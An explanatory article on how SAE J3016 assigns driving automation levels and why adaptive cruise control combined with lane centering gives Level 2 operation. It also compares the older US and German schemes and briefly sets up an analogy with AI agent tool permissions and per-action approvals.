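# How Driver-Assistance Features Combine into a Higher Automation Level, and Whether AI Agent Permissions Do the Same

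## What are driving automation levels, features and agent permissions?

Driving automation means hardware and software doing part or all of the driving on a sustained basis. SAE International, an association of engineers in the automotive, aerospace and commercial-vehicle industries, maintains the standard vocabulary for it in a document called J3016. The vocabulary includes six levels, from Level 0, where a person does all the driving, to Level 5, where the automation can drive anywhere a typically skilled person could.

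Adaptive cruise control and lane centering are each Level 1 features when used alone. Adaptive cruise control holds a car at a chosen speed and slows it when the car in front slows. Lane centering steers to keep the car in the middle of its lane. If a driver using adaptive cruise control also turns on lane centering, the car goes from Level 1 to Level 2, even though nothing new has been installed and each feature may work exactly as it does alone. SAE International's *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), a one-page chart in a version marked as a draft, lists the same two example features at both levels, joined by "OR" at Level 1 and by "AND" at Level 2, where they operate "at the same time".

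AI agents, which are programs that carry out tasks by taking actions in other software, raise a question that looks similar. The person who sets up an agent gives it permissions, such as one to write files and another to send email. Does an agent with both have a higher level of automation than an agent with only one, as the car does? Combining permissions might leave less for a person to do, and it might make more harm possible, but neither effect guarantees the other. The driving levels address only the first effect. They describe how a person and a system divide the work, and SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2026), the newest edition of J3016, includes an explicit note that it is not a safety standard.

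### The parts of driving

The levels divide up the *dynamic driving task*, which SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) defines as all the real-time work of operating a vehicle in traffic. This includes deliberate decisions on the road, such as when to overtake, and the tiny steering and braking corrections that a practised driver makes without thinking. It excludes choosing a destination or departure time, so a navigation app that plans the entire journey automates none of the dynamic driving task.

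*Lateral control* is sustained control of the vehicle's sideways position, which involves finding where the car sits between the lane lines and steering to keep it there. *Longitudinal control* is sustained control of speed and following distance by accelerating and braking. The remaining part of driving that matters for the levels is *object and event detection and response*, which means noticing what happens on the road, working out what it is and responding to it, for example by recognising that the shape ahead is a stopped lorry and braking. SAE International also counts planning manoeuvres and signalling to other road users as parts of driving, but the border between Levels 1 and 2 does not depend on them.

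In practice the parts overlap a little. A system cannot keep its distance from the car in front without detecting that car. The 2021 edition recognises that features at Levels 1 and 2 perform limited detection and response, tied to the kind of motion they control. The driver still has to complete this part of the task, because there are events that such a feature cannot recognise or cannot respond to. Someone using adaptive cruise control must still watch for a child at the kerb, even while the system correctly tracks the van ahead.

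*Fallback* is what the person or system does when the automation fails or leaves the conditions it was designed for. SAE International treats it as separate from the dynamic driving task, since a system able to do one may be unable to do the other. If adaptive cruise control fails, the driver goes back to doing all of the driving. A Level 3 traffic-jam feature that comes upon a crash scene alerts the person in the driver's seat and can keep driving for at least several seconds while that person prepares to take over. At Level 4, the system must perform the fallback itself. In one example from the 2021 edition, a driverless vehicle in a city centre has a system failure, turns on its hazard lights, moves to the shoulder, parks and summons help.

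### The six levels

The names and the division of work in this table come from the 2021 edition. "System" means the driving automation.

| Level | Lateral and longitudinal control | Object and event detection and response | Fallback | Conditions of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0: No driving automation | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1: Driver assistance | System does one, driver does the other | Driver | Driver | Limited |
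| 2: Partial driving automation | System does both | Driver | Driver | Limited |
| 3: Conditional driving automation | System | System | Person who stays ready to take over | Limited |
| 4: High driving automation | System | System | System | Limited |
| 5: Full driving automation | System | System | System | Unlimited |

Only one cell changes between Level 1 and Level 2. At both levels, the driver must do whatever part of the driving the system does not do, supervise the system, decide when to switch it on or off, and take over at once when necessary. The larger change comes between Levels 2 and 3. Up to Level 2, the person is driving, even with their feet off the pedals and while not steering. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire dynamic driving task while it is on, although at Level 3 someone must remain available for the fallback.

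The last column refers to a feature's operational design domain, or design conditions, which are the roads, speeds, weather, times of day and other circumstances in which its makers intend it to work. Because these conditions vary, a higher level doesn't necessarily mean a more sophisticated machine. SAE International points out that Level 4 people movers and airport shuttles have run for decades on enclosed courses, where physical barriers keep other traffic away. A Level 3 feature for open roads in mixed traffic and bad weather is much harder to build.

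For much the same reason, the levels are categories rather than points on a scale. The numbers run in sequence, but they don't rank systems by merit or technical sophistication, and fractional levels such as 2.5 are incorrect under J3016. At a higher level, the system only does a larger share of the work or can do its share in more conditions. The step from Level 1 to Level 2 in the motorway example is therefore a change of category, and it is a coincidence that adding one and one gives the right level.

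### What counts as a feature

With adaptive cruise control, the driver sets a speed and steers while the feature works the accelerator and brakes to keep a steady gap from the vehicle ahead. Supervising the feature still takes some attention. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver notices in a curve that the feature is not keeping its distance, and brakes. Lane centering follows the lane markings by making continual small steering corrections, while the driver controls the speed unless another feature does. If a camera fails and the feature can no longer detect the markings reliably, it may switch itself off with a warning message, and the driver then has to steer immediately.

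In this vocabulary, a *feature* is a driving automation function with one assigned level and one set of design conditions. Levels apply to features rather than vehicles, except for vehicles built only for driverless use. A single car might have Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 1 lane centering and a Level 3 feature for traffic jams on motorways. The phrase "a Level 2 car" is therefore ambiguous, since it may mean a car that has a Level 2 feature or a car that is currently operating at Level 2.

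The word *engaged* separates those two meanings. An engaged feature is switched on and operating, whereas an available feature is one that the car merely has. J3016 does not define the word separately, but the level a car exhibits at any moment depends on which features are engaged. The same car can therefore pass through several levels on one trip, and it returns to Level 0 whenever the driver turns everything off. This dependence on engaged features also makes possible a combination rule, which determines the level of several engaged features from the parts of driving they perform together.

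A system performs part of the driving task on a *sustained* basis if it keeps working both during events on the road and between them. Old-fashioned cruise control works continuously, but it doesn't respond to events, since it holds its speed regardless of the car in front. Automatic emergency braking responds to an event and does nothing the rest of the time. SAE International classes neither above Level 0. Lane centering is sustained because it steers all the time, while lane keeping assistance is not, because it intervenes only for a moment when the car is in danger of drifting out of its lane. Drivers could easily confuse the two, since both turn the wheel.

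### Who decides the level

Manufacturers assign each feature a level based on what they designed it to do. According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a feature's level from outside, because the level describes an intended division of roles and a test drive shows only what happened on that drive. A Level 4 feature on a prototype therefore remains Level 4 even when a test driver supervises from behind the wheel, ready to intervene. A person who falls asleep while a Level 3 feature is engaged is still officially responsible for the fallback. A driver who stops watching the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver, but is neglecting it.

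This makes the levels useful for telling people what they are supposed to do. It also makes a level weak evidence of what people actually do or how well a feature performs, and it means outsiders have to rely heavily on the manufacturer's account of its design.

### The editions of J3016

In 2013, the German Federal Highway Research Institute published a set of automation levels. SAE's committee largely adopted them, adding Level 5 and supporting definitions. The first edition, SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to On-Road Motor Vehicle Automated Driving* (2014), appeared in January 2014 and gave detailed definitions for only the highest three levels. SAE International's *J3016* (2016), the revision of September 2016, kept the names and numbers of the levels and clarified the differences between Levels 0, 1 and 2.

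SAE published another revision in June 2018. It prepared the April 2021 edition with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), which issued a technically equivalent text that August as *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021). The main changes that year concerned automation levels well above those of the two features in the motorway example. SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021) lists first a clearer distinction between Levels 3 and 4, along with new terms for remote support of vehicles.

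The September 2026 revision has new short descriptions of the levels, worded much like the earlier chart. Level 1 is now driver support for "steering OR speed" and Level 2 is driver support for "steering AND speed", both with continual supervision by the driver. SAE International says it changed the descriptions to make the differences among levels easier to understand, and warns in capitals that they are not the definitions. Someone who classifies features from the short descriptions alone can misclassify them. For example, a system that nudges a car back from a lane marking and then stops acting does support the driver's steering in the ordinary sense, but the 2026 edition, like the 2021 edition, excludes it from the levels because its help is momentary.

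### Agents and their permissions

Terms for AI agents are less settled than those for driving, and the same word can mean different things in different products. An *AI agent* is usually a program built around a language model that works on a task by choosing and taking actions in other software. A *tool* is something the agent uses to act, such as a function that saves a file or one that sends a message.

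Suppose the office manager of a small firm wants an agent to chase unpaid invoices. The firm's software has tools for reading the accounts folder, writing files and sending email from the firm's address. A *tool permission* lets the agent perform one of these kinds of action. The manager grants permission to read the folder and write files, but not to send email. The agent reads the invoices, finds eleven overdue, and saves a list of them with a draft reminder for each customer, but it can't send the reminders.

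She grants that permission too, on the condition that she sees every message before it goes out. Her consent to each reminder is an *approval*. She gives the permission in advance for a kind of action, while each approval covers one particular action, such as sending this email to this customer. The email stays in the drafts until she approves it. An agent can therefore have a permission and still need a person's approval each time it uses it.

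A *session* lasts from her request until the agent finishes or she shuts it down. Permissions apply together during a session, so by the end of the afternoon this agent can read the accounts, write files and (with her approval) send email. A new session the next morning might start with fewer or different permissions.

SAE avoids the word "autonomous" for cars, partly because popular usage has broadened its meaning from independent decision-making to the functioning of an entire system. The word is commonly used for AI agents. *Agent autonomy* is how far an agent carries a task forward without a person taking part, and researchers have proposed separate scales for it. In this office, it depends on how much of the invoice-chasing the manager still does herself. *Scope of action* is the range of effects an agent's permissions allow it to produce. Here, those effects run from a new file in a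 folder to a message in a customer's inbox.

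## Why do two Level 1 features become Level 2 when both are engaged?

Turning on lane centering while adaptive cruise control is running moves a car from Level 1 to Level 2, because the definition of Level 1 excludes systems that control steering and speed at once, and the definition of Level 2 covers them. How well either feature works does not affect the level.

### The definitions, phrase by phrase

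The 2018 and 2021 editions of SAE International's J3016 define Levels 1 and 2 in the same words. At Level 1, a driving automation system performs "either the lateral or the longitudinal vehicle motion control subtask", "but not both simultaneously", and the driver "performs the remainder" of the dynamic driving task. At Level 2, the system performs both subtasks, while the driver "completes" the object and event detection and response and supervises the system. Both definitions require the system to perform its work on a sustained basis and only within the conditions the feature is designed for.

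Lateral and longitudinal refer to directions of motion, not to particular controls in the car. Differential braking turns a car by slowing the wheels on one side more than the other, and SAE International counts it as a means of lateral control. A lane centering feature that uses the brakes in this way therefore provides only lateral control.

The phrase in brackets keeps the two levels from overlapping. In ordinary English, "either A or B" often allows both. An employer who asks for either French or German won't turn away an applicant who speaks both. If the Level 1 definition worked like that, a car with both features on would meet the definitions of Level 1 and Level 2, but SAE International insists that the levels are mutually exclusive.

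The word "simultaneously" matters too. If a driver uses adaptive cruise control for the first hour of a journey and lane centering for the second, but never both together, the car stays at Level 1 throughout, even though it has done both kinds of control by the end.

The driver's role also changes between the definitions. At Level 1, the "remainder" left to the driver includes the other direction of motion control, so someone using adaptive cruise control has to steer. At Level 2, the system controls both directions, and the driver "completes" the detection and response because the system already does a little of it. In one of SAE International's examples, a driver stands outside the car and holds down a button on the key fob while a Level 2 parking feature steers and moves the car into the space. The driver watches the car's path. If a dog wanders into the way, the driver lets go of the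 button and the car stops.

Only the Level 2 definition mentions supervision, but a note to the Level 1 definition imposes the same duty there.

The last premise is that a car's level at any moment depends on which features are engaged. With both features engaged, the system performs lateral and longitudinal control on a sustained basis. That rules out Level 0, and the bracketed words in the Level 1 definition rule out Level 1. The driver still has to complete the detection and response, which rules out Level 3 and leaves only Level 2. This argument would not have worked with the first edition, published in 2014, because SAE International described the lower levels there only as points of reference.

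### The combination rule

J3016 has no formula for combining features. The rule here is an explanatory reconstruction, and its notation is not SAE International's. The rule collects every part of driving that at least one engaged feature performs, then determines the level from that set.

Let *E* be the set of engaged features, *f*₁ to *f*ₙ. For each feature *f*, let *P*(*f*) be the set of parts that its manufacturer designed it to perform on a sustained basis. The possible parts are lateral control, longitudinal control, and complete object and event detection and response. The covered set *C* is

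*C* = *P*(*f*₁) ∪ *P*(*f*₂) ∪ … ∪ *P*(*f*ₙ)

and the level follows from what *C* contains:

- Level 0 if *C* contains neither lateral nor longitudinal control.
- Level 1 if *C* contains exactly one of them.
- Level 2 if *C* contains both, but not complete object and event detection and response.
- Level 3 or higher if *C* contains all three parts. Fallback and design conditions then decide between Levels 3, 4 and 5.

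For adaptive cruise control, *P* is {longitudinal control}. For lane centering, it is {lateral control}. The union contains both, which gives Level 2.

The reconstruction stays close to SAE International's criteria for sorting systems into levels. Those criteria are whether the system performs either kind of motion control, whether it performs both simultaneously, whether it "also" performs the detection and response, whether it "also" performs the fallback, and whether design conditions limit it. SAE International also supplies a flow diagram for assigning a level to a single feature. The reconstruction adds the union, which allows the same criteria to be applied to several features as a group.

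*P*(*f*) lists what a feature is designed to do, so it doesn't change when the feature does its part badly. Adaptive cruise control that fails to keep its distance in a curve still has longitudinal control in its set. SAE International doesn't count such a lapse as a system failure if it comes from an inherent design limit and the feature otherwise keeps doing its part. But a feature that switches itself off is no longer engaged, so it drops out of *E* and the covered set shrinks.

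Every feature at these levels does some detection and response, so the rule counts it only when a feature does all of it. With both features on, the car detects more than it would with either alone, but the driver still has to notice the rest. SAE International draws driving as a set of nested loops, with motion control in the innermost. A Level 1 feature automates part of that loop, and Level 2 automates all of it. Complete detection and response belongs to the next loop, which isn't automated until Level 3.

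In principle, a designer could add narrow detectors until nothing was left for the driver to notice. Even then, the system would stay at Level 2, and the driver would still have the job of completing the detection and response, until the manufacturer designed the system for use without supervision and told the driver so.

### The four cases

Two features that are each either on or off give four cases.

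| Engaged | Covered by the system | Level | What the driver still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | Nothing | 0 | Steers, accelerates and brakes; watches the road and responds; plans manoeuvres and signals |
| Adaptive cruise control only | Longitudinal control | 1 | Steers; watches the road and responds; plans manoeuvres and signals; checks speed and gap |
| Lane centering only | Lateral control | 1 | Accelerates and brakes; watches the road and responds; plans manoeuvres and signals; checks lane position |
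| Both | Lateral and longitudinal control | 2 | Watches the road and responds; plans manoeuvres and signals; checks speed, gap and lane position |

In every row, responding can mean steering or braking. In its one-page chart, SAE International tells drivers at both Level 1 and Level 2 that they must steer, brake or accelerate as needed to maintain safety. At Level 2, the driver hands over routine motion control but may have to take back any of it without notice.

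In another SAE International example, a car with a faulty brake caliper is in stop-and-go traffic with a Level 2 system engaged. Whenever the brakes come on, the car pulls slightly to the left. The driver notices it leaving its lane and either corrects the steering or switches the system off. Nothing in the example suggests that a warning light comes on. SAE International expects even a driver using adaptive cruise control alone to monitor both the road and the feature, and not to wait for an alert.

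The last column of the table also shows that each feature takes a task from the driver but requires the driver to check that the feature is doing it properly. The rule counts only the tasks removed, so it doesn't measure how hard the remaining work is.

### Why this is not addition

Because the features' coverage combines as a union, the order in which the driver engages them doesn't affect the final level. A driver who starts with cruise control and one who starts with lane centering do different work until they engage the second feature, but both end up at Level 2. Two features that both control speed leave the car at Level 1, because covering the same part of driving twice adds nothing. Engaging another feature can never lower the level, because adding to a union doesn't remove anything already in it. However much individual features improve, the level stays the same unless *C* changes,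 which happens only when a whole part of driving passes to the system or back to the driver.

Level numbers are only labels, so the level of a combination has to be worked out from the parts of driving its features control, not by adding their numbers. Two features that both control speed don't make Level 2, and adding lane centering to an existing Level 2 feature doesn't make Level 3. Someone who knows only that two features are each Level 1 can't work out the level of the pair, because a Level 1 feature may control either steering or speed. The two middle rows of the table have the same level, yet in one the driver works the steering wheel and in the other the pedals.

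A heading in SAE International's 2018 edition, kept in 2021, calls level assignments "nominal, rather than ordinal". Nominal numbers only name categories, as bus route numbers do. Ordinal numbers rank things, as finishing places in a race do. Neither kind can be added, because addition requires a unit, and there is no unit of automation that Level 1 has one of and Level 2 has two of.

The heading arguably claims too much. The levels may imply no ranking by merit, but they are still ordered by how much of the driving the system does. SAE International itself writes of a "step-wise progression through the levels", and under the combination rule, Level 2 covers everything that any Level 1 feature covers, plus one more thing. This ordering is still not enough to justify doing arithmetic with the levels.

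SAE International bans fractional levels for the same reason. Its example is a Level 3 feature that can bring the car to a safe stop by itself in most foreseeable conditions but not all. Calling it a "partial" Level 4 feature would violate the definitions, because someone must still be ready to take over. Carmakers in China have nevertheless advertised "L2.9 smart driving", a phrase that City News Service's *New China Standards on Smart Driving Focus on Safety, Liability* lists among the marketing buzzwords that two new mandatory national standards are expected to curb. A system sold as L2.9 may well handle more situations than an ordinary Level 2 system, but its driver has the same job. The fraction wrongly suggests that nine-tenths of that job has gone. The Chinese standard's term for Level 2, in City News Service's translation, is "combined driving assistance", which is a more accurate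 description.

### One Level 2 feature or two Level 1 features?

SAE International gives every feature exactly one level, and adaptive cruise control is a Level 1 feature. The text is hard to interpret when the driver adds lane centering. Two Level 1 features may now be running side by side, or the driver may have switched from the cruise control feature to a Level 2 feature that does both jobs.

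The one-feature reading has good support. In the 2018 edition, SAE International describes a vehicle with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 2 highway assistance, a Level 3 traffic-jam feature and Level 4 valet parking. From the user's standpoint, these features engage "sequentially, rather than simultaneously", even if they share much of their hardware and software. On this reading, pressing the lane centering button ends the Level 1 feature and begins a Level 2 feature, although the same radar keeps measuring the gap to the vehicle ahead.

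The 2021 edition keeps that passage and slightly reinforces it with two changes. SAE International added an example of a single Level 2 highway feature that maintains both lane position and distance. It also changed what the level depends on, from the functionality of the "driving automation system" in 2018 to the functionality of the "driving automation system feature" in 2021.

Other passages support the reading that two Level 1 features can together make Level 2. According to the scope statement, the "feature(s)" engaged determine the level, and the definition of operating a vehicle allows for support from "one or more" Level 1 or 2 features. SAE International's chart gives lane centering and adaptive cruise control "at the same time" as its Level 2 example. Both full editions also describe a car with Level 1 adaptive cruise control, Level 1 lane centering and a Level 3 traffic-jam feature,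 but no Level 2 feature. If the driver turns on the two Level 1 features together, the one-feature reading cannot classify the result as Level 2, because neither feature is Level 2, and the bracketed words in the definition rule out Level 1. Nothing in the example suggests that the car prevents this combination or that the list of features is incomplete, though a defender of the one-feature reading could argue either.

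The passage about sequence is weaker evidence than it looks. It covers four features at four different levels, so it doesn't address two Level 1 features, and separate lane centering is not among the four. The newest edition's scope statement doesn't settle the question either. SAE International keeps "feature(s)" there and doesn't say how many features provide the support at Level 2.

The readings are compatible if the level a manufacturer assigns to a feature is separate from the level at which the car operates. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering each remain Level 1 features while the car operates at Level 2. No feature then has two levels, so the levels stay mutually exclusive. This fits SAE International's recommended term for a car in this state, "Level 2 driving automation system-engaged vehicle", which attaches the level to the engaged system. This is an interpretation that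 SAE International doesn't spell out in the 2021 edition. The safest wording is that the two features produce Level 2 operation. "A Level 2 feature" is the right term when a manufacturer has designed one feature to do both jobs.

Whether the pair counts as one Level 2 feature or two Level 1 features makes no difference to the level on the motorway, provided that running at the same time is enough. Under the US road-safety regulator's 2013 levels, the features also had to be designed to work together. The distinction does affect the design conditions. A single Level 2 feature has one set of conditions, chosen by the manufacturer for both steering and speed control. Two Level 1 features have a set each, and the pair works as intended only where the sets overlap. If adaptive cruise control works down to a standstill but lane centering works only above 60 km/h, the driver has to steer again when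 traffic slows to 40 km/h, while the car continues to manage its speed. The car may not enforce the lane-centering limit. SAE International says that all Level 3 and 4 features are designed to monitor and enforce their own limits, and contrasts them with features at Levels 1 and 2. A driver who combines two Level 1 features may therefore have to remember two sets of limits and notice when the car is outside one of them.

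## Which combinations of features leave the level unchanged?

Engaging another feature raises the level only when that feature takes over a whole part of driving that the driver was still doing. A car can therefore gain a good deal of automation without changing level. These cases are easy to get wrong:

| Features in use | Level | Why the second feature doesn't raise it |
|---|---|---|
| Adaptive cruise control and automatic emergency braking | 1 | Emergency braking acts only in a hazard |
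| Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping assistance | 1 | The assistance steers for a moment, and the driver steers the rest of the time |
| Lane centering and conventional cruise control | 1 | Conventional cruise control doesn't respond to traffic |
| Two features that control speed | 1 | Neither of them steers |
| A Level 2 feature and automatic lane changes | 2 | The system already steers, and the driver still completes the detection and response |

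### Features that act only for a moment

The 2021 edition of SAE J3016 sorts features into three groups: those that only inform or warn the driver, those that perform part of the driving on a sustained basis, and those that step in briefly to avoid a crash. Levels above 0 apply only to the sustained group. One car can have features from all three groups, and the standard states that crash avoidance features may accompany automation at any level.

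Suppose a van cuts in front of a car using adaptive cruise control and stops, and automatic emergency braking halts the car just behind the van. For a second or two, the car brakes harder than cruise control would have made it, but the driver is responsible for steering and watching the road throughout, so the car stays at Level 1. An emergency feature that swerved around the van wouldn't change the level either, because according to SAE International, a momentary intervention doesn't change the driver's role.

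The automation level is a poor guide to which features do more for safety. SAE Update (2022), a magazine from the same organisation, reported that nobody yet knew whether Level 2 systems help drivers avoid crashes, while the benefits of crash avoidance features were better understood. So a feature that leaves the level unchanged may prevent more crashes than one that raises it.

Lane keeping assistance is a harder case because it steers, so together with adaptive cruise control it affects both steering and speed. But it steers only momentarily, so if the driver stops steering, the car drifts until the next correction. Even a feature that corrected the car's path every few seconds would not count as sustained if it did nothing between corrections.

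### Features that control only speed

Of the Level 1 pairs in the table, lane centering with conventional cruise control feels most like Level 2. On an empty motorway, the car steers itself and the driver's feet are off the pedals, as they would be with adaptive cruise control. But conventional cruise control doesn't slow the car when it catches up with a slower lorry, so the driver has to brake.

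Conventional cruise control is Level 0 by itself, so combining it with lane centering leaves the system at Level 1, the same as lane centering alone. A note in SAE International's 2018 edition could support an objection, because it includes "maintaining set speed" in longitudinal control, and conventional cruise control does that. But the note also lists detecting the vehicle ahead and keeping an appropriate gap, so maintaining speed is only part of longitudinal control. The 2021 edition drops the list and keeps the exclusion of conventional cruise control, which weakens the objection further.

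Adaptive cruise control also only holds a speed when the road ahead is empty. It still counts as sustained because it would respond if a lorry appeared.

SAE International notes that one version of adaptive cruise control may be intended only for high speeds and another only for low speeds. A car with both could manage its speed in a traffic jam and on the motorway. The second feature widens the conditions in which the driver gets help, but the level stays at 1 because the driver still has to steer at every speed.

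### Automatic lane changes

Adding automatic lane changes to a Level 2 system does not raise its level. The system may signal and steer into the next lane, and the most capable versions also decide when to change lanes, so the driver has less planning and signalling to do. But the system was already controlling both steering and speed, and the driver must still complete the detection and response. SAE International describes the entries in its table of levels as "minimum rather than maximum capabilities", so a Level 2 system can do more than the definition requires.

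A similar manoeuvre can also be Level 3. One of the 2021 examples is a Level 3 feature that overtakes a slower vehicle on a multi-lane highway after the person in the driver's seat activates it. From the next lane, it might look just like a Level 2 lane change. But if a motorcycle is coming up fast from behind, the system must detect it at Level 3, whereas at Level 2 the driver has to see it if the system doesn't.

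### Why driver support doesn't add up to Level 3

Every feature at Levels 1 and 2 misses some road events. In 2022, according to SAE Update, few Level 2 systems monitored traffic lights, and some might fail to hold the lane on a tight curve or respond properly to a vehicle cutting in. Newer systems may do better, but the driver still has to handle whatever they miss.

Two features together may handle many more events than either does alone. But for the driver to have nothing left to detect, they would have to handle every event that needs a response while they are on, and nobody can list all of those in advance. For example, a mattress might fall off a trailer, or a police officer might wave traffic onto the hard shoulder. Narrow detectors cover only the events their designers thought of, so combining them doesn't provide complete detection and response.

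*D* also grows as features are added. In the 2021 edition, SAE International counts the automation's own undiagnosed errors among the events that someone must detect. For example, a lane centering feature might mistake a tar seam for a lane marking and start to follow it, which couldn't happen before the car had the feature. The feature can't report an error it hasn't diagnosed, and at Levels 1 and 2 the driver has to catch it.

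Level 3 also requires abilities that a driver-support feature doesn't need and that automatic lane changes don't provide. The system must engage only within its design conditions, recognise when it is about to leave them, detect its own failures and prompt the person to take over in good time.

A manufacturer could build a Level 3 system from parts that each do only some of the detection, since SAE International requires only that the hardware and software be "collectively capable" of the entire driving task. But the manufacturer has to design the combined system to perform that entire task, and adding together features meant for a supervising driver doesn't meet that requirement.

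Adding automatic stopping to Level 2 features doesn't raise their level. Some cars with these features brake to a stop if the driver shows no sign of supervising. This resembles the fallback of a higher level, but supervising is still the driver's job, and the car stops because the driver has neglected it.

### "Level 2+"

Carmakers and analysts often call the most capable driver-support systems "Level 2+", or sometimes "L2++". S&P Global's *Why level 2+ is outpacing level 3 autonomous driving* (2026) uses the label for advanced systems that leave the driver responsible. SAE International bans both fractional and qualified levels, so a Level 2+ system is Level 2 under J3016.

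The "plus" in Level 2+ can still refer to useful features. UN Regulation 171, on driver control assistance systems, allows hands-free motorway driving and system-initiated lane changes, with constant monitoring of the driver. Ford's BlueCruise already permits hands-free driving in Greece under some conditions, and *Τα «επίπεδα» που θα αλλάξουν δραματικά τον τρόπο που οδηγάμε*, a guide on the Greek motoring site Autotypos, gives it as an example of Level 2. Rules on hands-free driving also vary by country. S&P Global reports that mainland China prohibits it at both Level 2+ and Level 3, while the United States never formally prohibited it.

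Mercedes-Benz's MB.Drive Assist Pro shows how much a supervised system can now do. Walford (2026), in *Autonomous & Self-Driving Vehicle News*, describes it as a "point-to-point" advanced driver-assistance system, meaning it helps along a route and not just on one stretch of motorway. Its US launch begins with an early access programme in selected Californian cities in December 2026.

The term "advanced driver assistance" doesn't identify a level. SAE International considers it too broad for technical definitions because it covers everything from collision warnings to adaptive cruise control. S&P Global includes Mercedes-Benz among the carmakers whose newest systems are Level 2+, which would put MB.Drive Assist Pro at Level 2. But S&P Global is an analyst firm, and under J3016 the manufacturer assigns the level.

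Mercedes-Benz also has a Level 3 system, Drive Pilot, which works in a much narrower range of conditions. Even after an upgrade in Germany, it runs at no more than 95 km/h. It has the higher level because it performs the whole driving task within those conditions, even though it can be used on far fewer roads. S&P Global expects Mercedes-Benz to drop Drive Pilot from the revised S-Class and EQS in 2026, and says BMW is discontinuing its own Level 3 system in the revised 7 Series.

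S&P Global attributes the retreat to high cost, weak demand, limited usefulness and slow regulation. It also says manufacturers become liable at Level 3 and above, which gives them a reason to keep even a very capable system at Level 2. That liability comes from the law, since J3016 defines only technical roles.

### When lane centering drops out

A car can also drop a level without the driver choosing it. Suppose the driver is doing 110 km/h on the motorway with both features on, and the car reaches an old stretch of road where the lane markings have faded. Lane centering can no longer find the lane and switches itself off. Adaptive cruise control is still tracking the vehicle ahead, so it stays on. Only longitudinal control remains in the covered set, and the car is back at Level 1. (In a car whose design switches both features off together, it would be at Level 0.)

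The driver must now start steering immediately. That includes judging where the lane is, which may be hard for a person too if the markings are too faded for a camera to detect. As before, the driver must also watch the road and check that cruise control is keeping a proper gap. The driver now has to decide whether to slow down as well. They might well want to on a road with no visible lanes, but cruise control will keep holding the set speed, or following the vehicle ahead, until they intervene.

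The driver has little time to notice that lane centering has disengaged. At 110 km/h the car covers about 31 metres every second. If the wheels straighten when the feature disengages in a bend with a radius of one kilometre, the car will be almost 1.9 metres off its path after two seconds, which is enough to put part of it in the next lane. The car won't slow down in the meantime, so its speed gives the driver no clue. The level changes as soon as the feature disengages, and steering becomes the driver's job, but nobody steers until the driver notices.

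By contrast, in one of SAE International's 2021 examples, a Level 3 feature crosses a short gap in the lane markings by using other information, such as a digital map or the path of the vehicle in front. When the markings disappear again for longer, it asks the person to take over and keeps driving in the meantime.

Lane centering may also falter over a short gap in the markings without switching off. The car then stays at Level 2, even if it is steering badly. A driver who feels the car drift may not know whether the feature has made a mistake or switched off, but has to take the wheel in either case. If it has switched off, the car is now at Level 1, and a driver who lets go again, assuming lane centering is still on, will have no help with steering.

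## Must combined features be coordinated, or only run at the same time?

Under J3016, combined features only need to run at the same time. Adaptive cruise control and lane centering produce Level 2 operation even if they exchange no information. US regulators once also required the features to be designed to work together. Coordination still affects safety, because a cruising speed that suits a straight road can be too fast for lane centering in a bend.

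### The 2013 US levels

In 2013, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) published its own five levels of vehicle automation, numbered 0 to 4. Several states were passing laws on self-driving cars, and the agency thought people were confusing crash avoidance, communication between vehicles and self-driving.

At Level 1 in NHTSA's *Preliminary Statement of Policy Concerning Automated Vehicles*, a car may have several automated functions, but "they operate independently from each other". At Level 2, the car automates two or more of its main controls through functions "designed to work in unison", so that the driver doesn't have to operate them. NHTSA's example of Level 2 is adaptive cruise control combined with lane centering.

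The definition doesn't explain "in unison". It could mean that the functions exchange information, so that the car slows down when the steering nears its limit. It could also mean only that the manufacturer intended drivers to use the functions together. This second reading is much closer to J3016.

NHTSA also gave a more practical test, writing that the major distinction between Levels 1 and 2 is that a Level 2 driver can have hands off the wheel and a foot off the pedals at the same time. The two tests can give different results. Suppose a car's cruise control and lane centering come from different suppliers, share no data and have separate buttons. A driver who turns both on could physically let go of the wheel and pedals, which points to Level 2, but the functions operate independently, which points to Level 1.

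Level 1 is the better reading because its definition expressly allows for several independent functions. It still fits badly, because the same definition limits the system to helping with either steering or speed, "but not both", and this car helps with both.

| What the driver has switched on | J3016 | 2013 US levels |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional cruise control | 0 | 1 |
| Adaptive cruise control | 1 | 1 |
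| Adaptive cruise control and lane centering, designed to work together | 2 | 2 |
| Adaptive cruise control and lane centering, operating independently | 2 | 1, with the difficulty above |

The first row differs for another reason. NHTSA did not require a function to respond to traffic on a sustained basis, so it put conventional cruise control, automatic braking and electronic stability control at Level 1. Stability control had been mandatory on new light vehicles in the US since model year 2011, so every one of them had Level 1 technology.

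The agency dropped its own scheme three years later, when NHTSA's *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* (2016) adopted SAE's levels.

### The German categories and the carmakers' report

The German categories that SAE largely adopted did not require coordination either. The Federal Highway Research Institute (BASt) called driving "assisted" when the system handled either steering or speed and the driver handled the other. It called driving "partially automated" when the system handled both and the driver monitored it constantly. These correspond to SAE's Levels 1 and 2, but BASt's highest category, "fully automated", is closer to SAE's Level 4 than to Level 5.

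A group of carmakers stated the simultaneity rule more plainly than either SAE or BASt. *Automated Vehicle Research for Enhanced Safety* (Tellis, Engelman and colleagues, 2016) reported a project by the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership, a research consortium whose members on this project were Ford, General Motors, Mercedes-Benz, Nissan, Toyota and Volkswagen Group of America. NHTSA sponsored the work, but the carmakers preferred SAE's levels to NHTSA's. Two of their five criteria were that every system should have a unique classification and that engineers should be able to work out the requirements from a design proposal, before development is complete.

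The consortium applies a level to all the functions that a driver can engage at the same time, regardless of which system or feature delivers them. In its example, Level 1 lane centering and Level 1 adaptive cruise control deliver "Level 2 capability" when the driver engages both. Its table of levels also allows "one or more systems" to provide the two kinds of control at Level 2. This is good evidence for the reading that two Level 1 features can together produce Level 2 operation. SAE International didn't put the lane-centering example into J3016, but it does credit the consortium's project with lessons that it used in the 2018 revision.

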